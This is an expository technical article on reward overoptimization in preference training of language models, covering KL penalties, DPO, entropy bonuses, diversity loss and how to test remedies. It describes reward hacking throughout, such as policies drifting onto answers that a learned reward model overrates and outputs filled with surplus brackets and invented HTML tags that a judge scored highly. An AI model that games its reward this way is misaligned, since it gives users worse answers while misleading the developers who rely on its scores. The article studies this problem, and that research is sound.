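# Entropy bonuses, diversity-preserving objectives and diversity-triggered early stopping in preference optimization

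## Reward overoptimization, loss of diversity, and how to test a remedy

In preference training, developers adjust a language model that already writes fluently so that people like its answers better. Asking people about every answer would cost too much, so developers train a second model on a set of human comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. These scores are an imperfect measure of what people prefer. Early in training, answers improve as their scores rise, but later the scores can keep rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this reward overoptimization and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

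The same training tends to make the answers to any one prompt more alike, so several remedies for overoptimization try to keep the answers varied. Some reward the model for spreading its probability more evenly (an entropy bonus) or change the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Others train it towards a fixed distribution instead of the highest score, reward answers for differing from one another, or stop training when variety falls. Keeping answers varied may not keep them good, and a careless experiment can easily give the wrong result, because anything that slows training also postpones the damage from overoptimization.

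### The training objective and its optimum

The model being trained is called the policy, written π(y|x), and is a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x. It starts as a copy of the reference model, π_ref, which is usually a model already trained on good example answers. The reward model gives each answer a score, r(x, y). Developers fit the reward model to human choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)). Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula uses only differences between scores, so a score of zero has no special meaning.

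The number r is the proxy reward. It stands in for the gold reward, which is human judgement or, in experiments that need many thousands of judgements, a separate and stronger reward model or judge.

Developers rarely maximize the proxy reward by itself. The usual objective, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives in its standard form, subtracts a penalty for drift:

average of r(x, y) over the policy's answers − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

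The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own answers. This is called the reverse KL; the forward KL averages over the reference model's answers instead. A divergence of 7.4 nats means that a typical answer from the policy is about 1,600 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. In practice, the training code computes the log-difference and applies the penalty at each token (a word or piece of a word), but adds the reward model's score only once, at the end of the answer.

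The coefficient β sets the price of drift, and the objective has an exact solution for every β above zero. Let p(y|x) be the distribution proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), and let Z(x) be the sum that makes its probabilities add up to one. Solving for r and substituting it into the objective gives

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ p)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π equals p. The objective therefore reaches its optimum at p, the target distribution, which weights each of the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward. Any answer with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under p, whatever its reward.

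Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses this solution to skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, set out the derivation. Turn the formula for the optimum around, and the reward becomes β log(p(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus β log Z(x). Put that into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the Z terms cancel, since both answers belong to the same prompt. What remains is a loss in which only the policy and the reference model appear. With y_w for the preferred answer and y_l for the rejected one, it is

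−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

A developer can minimize the DPO loss on a dataset of human comparisons without sampling from the policy. The related losses IPO and SLiC use the same difference of log-ratios, but IPO applies a quadratic function to it and SLiC applies a hinge function.

### Why maximizing a score narrows the answers

Suppose, as an invented example, that a prompt has three possible answers with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and that the reward model scores them 1, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the optimal policy assigns them probabilities of about 0.43, 0.34 and 0.23. The third answer's probability rises to about 0.86 at β = 0.25 and 0.9996 at β = 0.1. The first two answers keep their ratio of five to four throughout, but at β = 0.1 their combined probability is only about 0.0004.

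The arithmetic is the same whether or not the third answer deserves its extra point. The policy loses variety either way, but it gains quality if the point is deserved and loses quality if the point is the reward model's error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, describes the case of error, in which a policy trained without the penalty can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

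The narrowing comes from maximizing the average score. Any probability on the second-best answer lowers that average, so the best policy for the score alone puts all its probability on the top answer, except in exact ties, which are rare with learned scores. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and that the KL term only opposes it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty leaves every answer with some probability if the reference model does, and concludes that the penalty avoids collapse. This guarantee is weak, because an answer with a probability of 0.0002 satisfies it but would rarely appear in a sample of twenty. The same paper notes that as the penalty shrinks, the optimum concentrates near the top-scoring answers.

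A reward that only marks answers right or wrong produces many ties. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, point out that the KL-penalized optimum preserves the reference model's probability ratio between any two equally rewarded answers. They check this in a toy problem with 100 possible actions, where two separate quarters of the range earn the reward. Training with any positive KL weight covers both quarters.

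But real training may not reach that optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains tiny models that choose each token based only on the previous one, using a reward that marks each output as valid or invalid. Across eight random starting models, with β at 0.02, validity averaged 0.996 while entropy fell to an average of 0.23, close to zero. Models this restricted may be unable to represent the optimum, and the closest policy they can represent, as measured by reverse KL, may produce only a narrow range of outputs.

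"Variety" has several meanings here, and a remedy can protect one without the others. Most training code measures policy entropy as how evenly probability is spread over the next token, averaged along the answer. Variety of wording is how much the sampled answers differ as text. Variety of meaning is how much they differ in what they propose, such as a different proof, plot or recommendation. A policy that is split evenly between "thus" and "hence" at every step, but always gives the same proof, has high entropy and varied wording but no variety of meaning. A policy whose first token selects one of two very different proofs, each always written in the same words, has low average entropy but more of the variety that a user would notice.

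To measure variety of meaning, Nicolicioiu and colleagues built a task in which the model must find a path through a graph. Each valid path runs through things of one kind, such as birds or fruits, so the number of kinds in 64 sampled answers is a count of strategies. They also track functional diversity, the rate at which further samples solve problems that earlier samples missed. This rate is reflected in the slope of pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. They report that token entropy captures neither kind of diversity. Stable token entropy is therefore poor evidence that a method has prevented diversity collapse, meaning a large loss of variety among the answers sampled for one prompt.

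### The gold-reward experiment

Detecting overoptimization requires measuring the gold reward repeatedly during training, which is very expensive with human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, an approach most later work has borrowed. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

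They optimized against the proxy in two ways. The first was PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that updates the policy in small steps. The second was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from the policy and selects the one with the highest proxy score, without changing any parameters. One of their examples shows the effect on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10 and a small proxy, the selected answer was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the selected answer was about tornadoes, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy (at n = 30,000, an answer about potholes scored well on both), but the averages over many questions were smooth enough to fit with a formula.

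For reinforcement learning the formula is

R(d) = d (a − b log d), with d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where R is the gold reward, counted from zero at the reference model, and a and b are constants fitted to the runs. For best-of-n the gold reward followed d (a − b d) instead. Gold reward rises, flattens and falls as the policy moves away from its starting point. The fit does not hold very near the start, where the formula would have an infinite slope, but elsewhere it predicted well. The authors chose the best-of-n form on data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then held up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

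In the reinforcement-learning runs, a hardly changed with proxy size, but b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so bigger proxies gave a later and higher peak. More comparison data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, with policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaking at nearly the same KL.

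Gao and colleagues mainly suspect that gold reward falls because the policy moves into regions not covered by the proxy's training data, where patterns the proxy learned (such as longer answers being better) no longer hold. They argue that random noise alone can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus well-behaved random noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for lucky noise, so gold reward would rise less than the proxy score predicted. But there would still be a gain, however strong the optimization.

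The paper lists limits of this setup. Because the gold model is also a model, its errors may resemble those of the proxies more than human errors would. The experiment also doesn't capture the gap between what labellers mark and what people want.

DPO can overoptimize even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew. In runs with a loose constraint, performance peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao's formula also fitted these results, with win rate in place of gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL and about the same as that of a quadratic in d. IPO overoptimized least, with little or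 no decline at the largest model size.

They attribute this to the data, which leave the loss badly underdetermined. For example, a prompt may have three possible answers, with people in the dataset disagreeing about the first two and never seeing the third. The DPO loss is then equally low for a policy that splits its probability between the first two answers and for one that puts all of it on the third.

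### Does a KL penalty do more than stop training early?

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments with no KL penalty. When they varied the penalty, the curve of gold reward against KL, which measures how far the policy has moved, stayed the same whatever the size of the penalty, including zero. The penalty only made the policy settle at some point along this curve (the frontier), and they describe its effect on gold reward as "akin to early stopping". They add that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings the experimenter chooses, such as step size. Even their runs without a penalty were restrained, because PPO itself restrains each update.

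The same experiment also showed that, at any given KL, the penalized runs had a higher proxy reward than the unpenalized ones but no more gold reward. A penalized run therefore reaches any given proxy reward at a smaller distance from the reference model. Past the peak in gold reward, a smaller distance means more gold reward, so the penalized run looks better when the two are compared at equal proxy reward, although its highest gold reward is no higher.

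This bears on the best-known claim to the contrary, which comes from image generation. In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by reinforcement learning. They state that the KL penalty is "not empirically equivalent to early stopping". One of their rewards came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses object detection to check whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, colour and position. Training raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95 both with and without the penalty. On other prompts, ImageReward, a learned score of human preference, rose from 0.87 to 1.03 with the penalty but fell to 0.44 without it. A separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 4.01 with the penalty and to 2.77 without it. The penalized run took longer.

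*dFlowGRPO* (2026) reports much the same result for another family of image models. After 3,300 steps, the GenEval score was 0.93 with or without the penalty, and results on most other rewards were better with it.

Stopping the unpenalized run early would presumably not have matched the penalty's result, since an earlier checkpoint would have had a lower GenEval score. The penalty is therefore a real gain for somebody who wants both accurate object counts and attractive pictures, but this compares the runs at equal proxy reward. Liu and colleagues base their claim on the learning curves of the two kinds of run, and their table scores one finished checkpoint of each, with no early-stopped one. If the unpenalized run reached an ImageReward of 1.03 before falling to 0.44, then on that measure alone the penalty only allowed longer training. The result is compatible with what Gao and colleagues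 saw.

In the image experiments, one reward was PickScore, a learned score of human preference. Dropping the penalty with this reward did not reduce measured quality, but the images converged on a single style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical images. The authors suspect that PickScore overlaps too much with the quality measures for them to detect any harm.

*GRPO-Guard* (2025), also on image models, notes that a penalty can slow gains in true performance as well as in the proxy score, and that early stopping can end training while the policy could still improve.

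### Improvement, delay and masking

A remedy helps only if it raises the highest gold reward that training can reach, or produces a better policy at the same distance from the reference model. It has only delayed overoptimization if training reaches the same peak later, and has masked it if the answers stay varied while gold reward falls as before. Masking may be the worst outcome for a developer who monitors diversity to detect overoptimization, because diversity no longer drops when gold reward does.

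An invented example with Gao's formula illustrates the difference. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1, at d = 2.72 or a KL of 7.4. The gold reward there is about 1.36. If d grows by 1 every thousand training steps, the peak comes after about 2,700 steps. Halving that speed, with a smaller step size or any term in the objective that resists change, delays the peak to about 5,400 steps but leaves its height at 1.36.

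The slow run nevertheless looks better when the two are compared at step 4,000. By then the original run has passed its peak and fallen to 1.23, while the slow run is at 1.31 and still rising. A paper could report those two numbers and call the slow method robust to overoptimization.

A remedy that lowers b to 0.45 does something different:

| KL from the reference model | Gold reward, b = 0.5 | Gold reward, b = 0.45 |
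|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) | 1.50 |
| 11.5 | 1.32 | 1.53 (peak) |
| 25 | 0.98 | 1.38 |
| 54.6 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

The new peak of about 1.53 is higher than any point on the old curve, so early stopping alone could not have reached it. Masking has no column because it would repeat the b = 0.5 figures, with a constant entropy reading.

To tell these cases apart, an experiment should compare methods at matched KL or matched proxy reward, never at a matched number of steps, though neither kind of matching is reliable alone. Matching proxy reward can make a penalty look better than it is, for the reason given above. Matching KL can mislead when the methods are of different kinds. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same result, and they warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across algorithms.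 A policy can move a long way in directions that affect neither the proxy nor the true reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. This matters when a remedy replaces the KL penalty with another measure of distance, such as chi-squared, because the new method will use KL differently. Comparing each method at its peak avoids these problems.

Each method also needs its own best coefficient. A new method with ten tuned settings will usually beat a KL penalty with one default setting, and the result says little about either. And the baseline should include early stopping, that is, the unmodified method at its best checkpoint. Otherwise a remedy that only delays the decline gets credit for avoiding it. (Finding that checkpoint requires some estimate of gold reward. Proposals to use falling entropy as the signal to stop are attempts to do without one.)

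A study that meets most of these conditions shows that the frontier can move. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeated the gold-model experiment on summaries of Reddit posts. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer against the average of a group of answers to the same prompt, and periodically reset the reference model in the KL penalty to the current policy. At the same KL from the initial model, runs with resets had higher gold scores than runs with an ordinary KL penalty of any weight tested. A 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% without, as scored by the gold model. One of the four models showed no gain, with win rates of 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without.

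According to the paper's analysis, resetting the reference i times has the same optimum as an ordinary penalty with β divided by i. Yet the two methods produce different outcomes, so the route that training takes evidently affects how much gold reward a policy ends up with. The paper proposes that long training between resets lets the policy settle on a flat part of the reward landscape, where small changes to the policy make little difference to the score, and that the proxy is more accurate there. In its experiments, the proxy's error did fall as the landscape flattened.

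Ackermann and colleagues also tested the KL penalty against early stopping more directly, on a dataset of general instructions. They tuned the strength of each regularizer separately for each model size and used win rate to decide when to stop each run early. GPT-4.1-Nano, a language model, both supplied the preferences and judged the results. Compared with no regularization, a KL penalty raised the win rate from 21.7% to 27.6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 44.2% to 52.8% for the 3-billion-parameter model. The penalty therefore improved the best result, contrary to the 2022 finding. The hyperparameters Gao and colleagues worried about may explain the difference. The later experiments took a single step on each batch of samples, without PPO's built-in limits on updates, so an explicit penalty could have a larger effect. This explanation is a guess, since no experiment has yet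 isolated the cause.

### What verifiable rewards can show

Much of the recent work on entropy and diversity uses mathematics and code tasks, where a program can check the answer. With a verifiable reward like this, the proxy reward is nearly the same as the gold reward, so drift from the reference model poses little danger. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent large training runs for reasoning have dropped the KL penalty.

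Loss of diversity still does harm in this setting, but it does so by limiting exploration. A policy that has settled on one way of solving a problem stops producing the unusual attempts that would have succeeded, so training has nothing new to reinforce. A method that keeps the policy varied can raise accuracy by improving exploration. That gain doesn't show whether the method would help against errors in a learned reward, because the reward here had hardly any errors to exploit.

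Preserving diversity could even hurt. In best-of-n sampling, raising n only widens the search. If a correct checker selects the answer, drawing more samples can only improve the chance of getting a right one. With a learned reward, Gao and colleagues found that gold reward eventually falls as n grows, since a wider search also turns up more answers that the learned reward overrates.

Ackermann and colleagues trained models on the same grade-school mathematics problems with both kinds of reward and found that the effect of the KL penalty depended on the reward. When a program checked the answers, the penalty lowered the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 52.1% to 44.2% and made almost no difference at 1.5 billion (72.9% without it, 72.4% with it). When a small language model judged the answers instead, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to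 1.9% after training without the penalty, but rose to 55.5% with it. Although the judge was given the correct answers, it gave high scores to the surplus brackets and invented HTML tags that filled the policy's output in unpenalized training of this kind. Testing only the program-checked reward would have made the penalty look useless or harmful.

A decline in accuracy under a verifiable reward is not necessarily overoptimization. On a harder set of mathematics problems, with a rule-based reward and no regularization, accuracy on the most difficult fifth of questions fell from 15.2% at step 250 to 14.3% at step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest fifth rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. The paper describes this as a mild form of reward hacking, but wrong answers were not rewarded as correct. Training favoured the questions on which reward was easy to get. A remedy that corrects this imbalance improves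 the optimizer, but its effect when the reward model is flawed would still need to be measured.

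## Entropy bonuses

Entropy bonuses are older than language-model training. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) traces them to 1991 work by Williams and Peng and lists several well-known algorithms for games and robotics that adopted them. In those fields, the bonus encourages exploration by keeping an agent from putting all its probability on the first action that works.

In preference training, developers also hope that an entropy bonus will keep the policy from putting all its probability on an answer that the reward model overrates. A bonus can encourage exploration well without preventing this.

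### Forms of the bonus

The most common form is a term in the loss. At each position in a sampled answer, the policy has a probability for every token a in the vocabulary, and the entropy at that position is

H_t = −Σ_a π(a | prompt and earlier tokens) · log π(a | prompt and earlier tokens)

The entropy H_t at position t is zero when one token has all the probability and about 10.8 nats when 50,000 tokens have equal shares. The developer averages H_t over the positions, multiplies the average by a coefficient α and adds the result to the objective.

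The developer can also add the bonus to the reward, replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y) − α log π(y|x). The added term is larger for answers to which the policy assigns lower probability. Its average over the policy's answers is α · H(π), where H(π) is the entropy of the distribution over whole answers.

The two forms measure nearly the same thing, since the entropy over whole answers equals the expected sum of the token entropies along an answer, but they affect the policy differently. The loss term flattens the token distribution at each position in the sampled answers. In the gradient of the whole-answer entropy, which Shen derives, each token also gets credit for the improbability of every token after it. The policy can therefore increase its bonus by steering towards passages where its next-token entropy is high, or by writing longer answers, because each extra token adds to the sum. Dividing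 by the length of the answer removes most of the incentive to write longer answers.

With either form, the developer can fix α in advance or let it adapt. An adaptive scheme sets a target value or range for the entropy, then raises α when the measured entropy falls below the target and lowers α when it rises above.

Methods like DPO never sample from the policy, so the entropy weight has to enter through the formula for the optimal policy, which requires splitting the KL penalty into an entropy term and a cross-entropy term.

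### The entropy bonus inside the KL penalty

Writing out the definition of the KL divergence gives

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π) + β · (average of log π_ref(y|x) over the policy's answers)

The first term on the right is an entropy bonus with coefficient β. The second rewards the policy for answers that are likely under the reference model. Training with a KL penalty therefore already includes an entropy bonus, and replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus of the same strength only removes the second term.

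An invented example shows how much that term matters. Suppose a prompt has one good answer with a reward of 1 and a million nonsense answers with a reward of 0 each. With an entropy bonus alone, the optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r/α). At α = 0.1, the good answer has a weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the nonsense answers have a combined weight of 1,000,000, so the good answer gets about 2% of the probability. Now suppose a reference model gives the good answer a probability of 1% and spreads the other 99% over the nonsense. With a KL penalty of the same strength, the optimal policy multiplies each weight by the answer's reference probability. The good answer then has a weight of about 220 and the nonsense answers have a combined weight of 0.99, so the good answer gets over 99% of the probability.

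A smaller coefficient would make the good answer likely, but there are far more than a million possible nonsense answers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 tokens, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 1,082. For one good answer to get half the probability when the rest are nonsense, α must be about 1/1,082, or 0.0009. With that α, if two good answers have rewards of 1 and 0.99, the optimal policy makes the better one about 50,000 times as likely as the other. So at the optimum, a coefficient small enough to make nonsense unlikely is too small to preserve the variety among good answers that the bonus was meant to protect.

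Training starts from the reference model, which gives random text almost no probability, and usually stops long before the optimum. An entropy bonus can therefore work for a while without the second term. How long it works depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

Developers can also keep both terms and weight them separately. Let the entropy have weight α and the reference term weight γ. The optimal policy is then proportional to

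π_ref(y|x)^(γ/α) · exp(r(x, y)/α)

Setting α = γ = β recovers the KL penalty, and γ = 0 leaves the plain entropy bonus. The same substitution that produces DPO gives a loss with two coefficients:

−log σ( α log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] − γ log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (Omura, Fujita and Kataoka, 2024) calls its version H-DPO and uses it mainly to reduce the entropy weight, which sharpens the policy. It reports better results than DPO, including on mathematics problems with several attempts allowed. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) separates the same two terms to increase diversity. It reports more varied wording and meaning, higher accuracy on hard problems with repeated sampling, and a wider range of social viewpoints in the answers.

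Two groups report gains from moving the same weight in opposite directions. Both results can hold because the weight acts like a temperature, and some tasks suit a cooler policy while others suit a warmer one. If γ stays at β while α changes, the optimum is the ordinary KL-penalized optimum raised to the power β/α and rescaled, which is equivalent to applying a temperature of α/β to whole answers. Ordinary temperature applies to one token at a time and gives a different distribution. Slocum and colleagues report that their method gives a better trade-off between quality and variety than ordinary temperature does.

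Raising probabilities to a power never changes their order, so an overrated answer that is the most probable at the KL-penalized optimum remains the most probable when the entropy weight increases, though its probability falls. Whether average quality improves depends on which answers gain the probability it loses. Determining this for a particular reward model would require plotting gold reward against distance from the reference model.

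### Guarantees against reward errors

The theoretical case for entropy bonuses is that a regularized policy maximizes the worst-case reward when an adversary can change the reward function within limits. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves a result of this kind for entropy. *Regularized Policies Are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) extends it to a broad class of regularizers, and *Your Policy Regularizer Is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) identifies which reward changes each regularizer protects against.

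For a policy that produces a whole answer in one step, a short derivation gives the core of these results. Let e(x, y) be the reward model's error, meaning the proxy reward minus the gold reward, so that e is positive for an overrated answer. Take the reference model's average of exp(e/β) and rewrite it as an average over the policy's answers:

average under π_ref of exp(e/β) = average under π of exp( e/β − log[π/π_ref] )

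The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Taking logarithms on both sides therefore gives

log(average under π_ref of exp(e/β)) ≥ (average of e under π)/β − KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and, after rearranging,

average error under π ≤ β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · log(average under π_ref of exp(e/β))

The last term does not depend on the policy, so the KL-penalized proxy reward minus a constant is a lower bound on the gold reward, and maximizing the penalized proxy raises this bound. The bound is tight when the error equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant. In that case, the reward model overrates exactly those answers that training has made more likely, which is roughly what happens when a policy has found an exploit.

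Suppose the reward model overrates one in 10,000 of the reference model's answers by 2 points and scores the rest correctly. The bound holds for any positive β, regardless of the coefficient used in training. With β = 0.25, the constant is about 0.07, so the average overrating is at most 0.32 after the policy has moved 1 nat from the reference model, and at most 1.07 after 4 nats. At about 7.7 nats the bound reaches 2 and stops being informative, because no answer is overrated by more than 2 points.

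This guarantee depends only on distance, so a run without a penalty that stops at 4 nats has the same protection as a penalized run that settles there. This is consistent with the finding by Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty acts like early stopping. The theorem also assumes that the average of exp(e/β) is modest. Rare but very large errors can make that average enormous, which is one reason for interest in the chi-squared divergence.

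The same theorem holds for an entropy bonus, with the uniform distribution over all strings replacing the reference model. The policy's divergence from the uniform distribution is the logarithm of the number of strings minus the policy's entropy. For answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, this divergence approaches 1,082 nats as the policy concentrates on one answer. It is 982 nats for a fluent, varied policy that averages 1 nat of entropy per token. At β = 0.1, the first term of the bound is then about 108 points of reward for the first policy and 98 for the second, while the scores that matter may differ by two or three points. A tiny β does not help, because the second term then approaches the reward model's largest error on any string.

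The second term is also a problem when the base is uniform, because it then averages the reward model's errors over strings of random tokens, and nobody knows how a reward model scores those. With the reference model as the base, it averages them over plausible answers, the kind on which developers train and test reward models. The guarantee for entropy alone is true but almost uninformative about language models.

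### Entropy bonuses with a learned reward

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, compared an entropy bonus with a KL penalty in online preference training, where the policy generates the answers that the reward model scores. They trained openly available Pythia models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, and in some runs 6.9 billion, to summarize Reddit posts. The training algorithm, RLOO, scores each answer against others sampled for the same prompt, as GRPO does. They measured quality by having GPT-4o-mini compare the policy's summaries with human-written summaries of the same posts.

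The KL runs used the reward r − β(log π − log π_ref), with β = 0.05 as the standard setting. The entropy runs used r − (β/|y|) log π, where |y| is the summary's length in tokens, with β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.5. Each run made about one pass through the data.

| Model | Regularizer | Learning rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | None (before reinforcement learning) | – | Win rate of 30–35% |
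| 1B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁶ | Overoptimized at every coefficient |
| 1B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ | Win rate of about 50–55% in runs with well-behaved KL |
| 1B | None | 10⁻⁷ | Win rate of about 50% |
| 2.8B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Overoptimized, never better than before training |
| 1B and 2.8B | KL penalty, well tuned | 10⁻⁶ | Strong results |

The 1-billion-parameter model appeared to succeed with the entropy bonus at the low learning rate, but slow training without the bonus did about as well. At 2.8 billion parameters, even slower training failed, while training with the KL penalty worked at a learning rate 20 times as high over the same number of steps.

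The researchers also tracked the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. With a well-tuned KL penalty, it rose and then grew only very slowly, whereas with the entropy bonus it climbed nearly linearly. The two model sizes ended at almost the same KL, but only the larger one had collapsed, so no single safe distance applies to both. Even with the KL penalty, small changes in the coefficient could cause overoptimization, and each model needed its own value.

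The KL between successive versions of the policy shows how fast the policy is changing. It stayed stable in the KL-penalized runs, including one that overoptimized because its penalty was too weak. It kept growing in the entropy runs, even in those that ended well. With the 2.8-billion-parameter model and the lowest learning rate, Çağatan and Akgün tried to slow the changes by tightening the limit that PPO-style training puts on each update, from 0.2 down to 0.0001, but the model still overoptimized.

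Unexpectedly, entropy declined and then stabilized in the strong runs but rose in the overoptimized ones. A developer watching for entropy collapse would have mistaken the failing runs for the healthy ones.

The paper concludes that the bonus made reward hacking worse. Rising entropy in failed runs does not establish that by itself, since a policy that drifts into strange text may become less certain of its next token even if the objective does not reward entropy. Penalizing entropy is a better test, and the researchers tried that too. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where every entropy bonus had failed, the smaller model trained stably with penalties of 0.05 and 0.1, and the run at 0.05 had a win rate competitive with the KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 was too weak, and coefficients of 0.2 or more stalled learning.

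For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, no entropy penalty gave a stable improvement. Coefficients below 0.05 constrained the policy, and coefficients of 0.1 or more led to overoptimization. This reverses the pattern in the smaller model and is hard to explain as an effect of the penalty. Each setting had only one run, so some of this may be chance.

The comparison with the KL penalty is weak because only the entropy term was divided by length, so the coefficients are not on the same scale. For the longest summaries, at 53 tokens, the largest entropy coefficient, 0.5, comes to about 0.009 per nat, against 0.05 per nat for the KL penalty. The smallest entropy coefficient comes to about 0.0002. Most of the entropy runs therefore had almost no regularization, which fits the similar result at a coefficient of zero.

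A stronger entropy bonus might not prevent the policy from exploiting the reward model, because the bonus does not depend on how likely an output is under the reference model. Suppose an ordinary summary has a proxy reward of 1 and a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −42 under the reference model. Another summary exploits the reward model for a proxy reward of 3. The policy has learned to produce it, so its log-probability is −20 under the policy but −80 under the reference model. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 per nat reduces the ordinary summary's reward to 0.9 and the exploit's to 0. An entropy bonus with the same coefficient raises them to 3 and 4. The bonus adds more to the ordinary summary's reward because the policy assigns it a lower probability, but the exploit still has the higher reward.

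The split suggests an experiment that is still missing, which would keep the entropy weight at 0.05 per nat and reduce only the weight on the reference term, step by step, to zero. It would also need to score each run at its best checkpoint. The paper gives only one win rate for each online run, so a 2.8-billion-parameter run that improved early and then collapsed would look the same as one that never improved. Even so, the bonus did not stop overoptimization at any coefficient tested, and nothing in the results suggests that it raised peak performance.

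### Why SimPO does better

SimPO is a preference-training method that works on a fixed dataset, as DPO does, but has no reference model. Its loss is

−log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − m )

where m is a margin by which the preferred answer must beat the rejected one. Çağatan and Akgün show that this is roughly what the DPO derivation produces from an entropy bonus in place of a KL penalty, with a coefficient of β/|y| and an added margin. Their derivation treats the coefficient as constant when it cancels the normalizing term and makes it depend on length afterwards. Letting it depend on length from the start gives the same loss with an extra β/|y_w| − β/|y_l| inside the brackets, which is small for answers of ordinary length.

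If SimPO comes from an entropy bonus, its good reputation needs explaining. The researchers give two reasons for it. First, SimPO learns only from answers already in the dataset, so training does not search for odd answers that score highly. Second, the margin partly replaces the reference model. In DPO, the difference between the two log-ratios includes a term for how much more likely one answer is than the other under the reference model. When the researchers trained the 1-billion-parameter model with DPO, this term's batch average stayed within a narrow range, so a constant could plausibly replace it. But a batch average hides how much the term varies between pairs, and a constant margin discards that variation.

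The contrast with online training looks smaller in the paper's SimPO runs than its framing suggests. On the Reddit summaries, with the 1-billion-parameter model and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, SimPO overoptimized at every margin from 0 to 2, and larger margins made it worse, although DPO works at that learning rate. SimPO did well at 2 × 10⁻⁷. The online entropy bonus showed the same pattern at this model size, failing at 10⁻⁶ and giving decent results at 10⁻⁷. In both cases, much of the improvement came from slower training, which kept the policy near its starting point. The clearest online failure is at 2.8 billion parameters, where the paper has no SimPO run for comparison.

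### Choosing a coefficient

In 2023, when PPO was the usual way to train chat models, Zheng, Dou and colleagues reported in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models* that entropy bonuses were so sensitive to settings that changing one clipping threshold by 10% broke training.

The more recent attempts to fix this all use verifiable rewards, so they test exploration and not protection from a flawed reward model. Shen begins with the observation that a bonus which helps greatly in robotics and games does little for language models on mathematics problems. He explains this with a bound on how far a trained policy can fall short of the best possible one. The bonus makes optimization easier, but it introduces a bias of up to

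α · ( H · log|A| − log|A*| )

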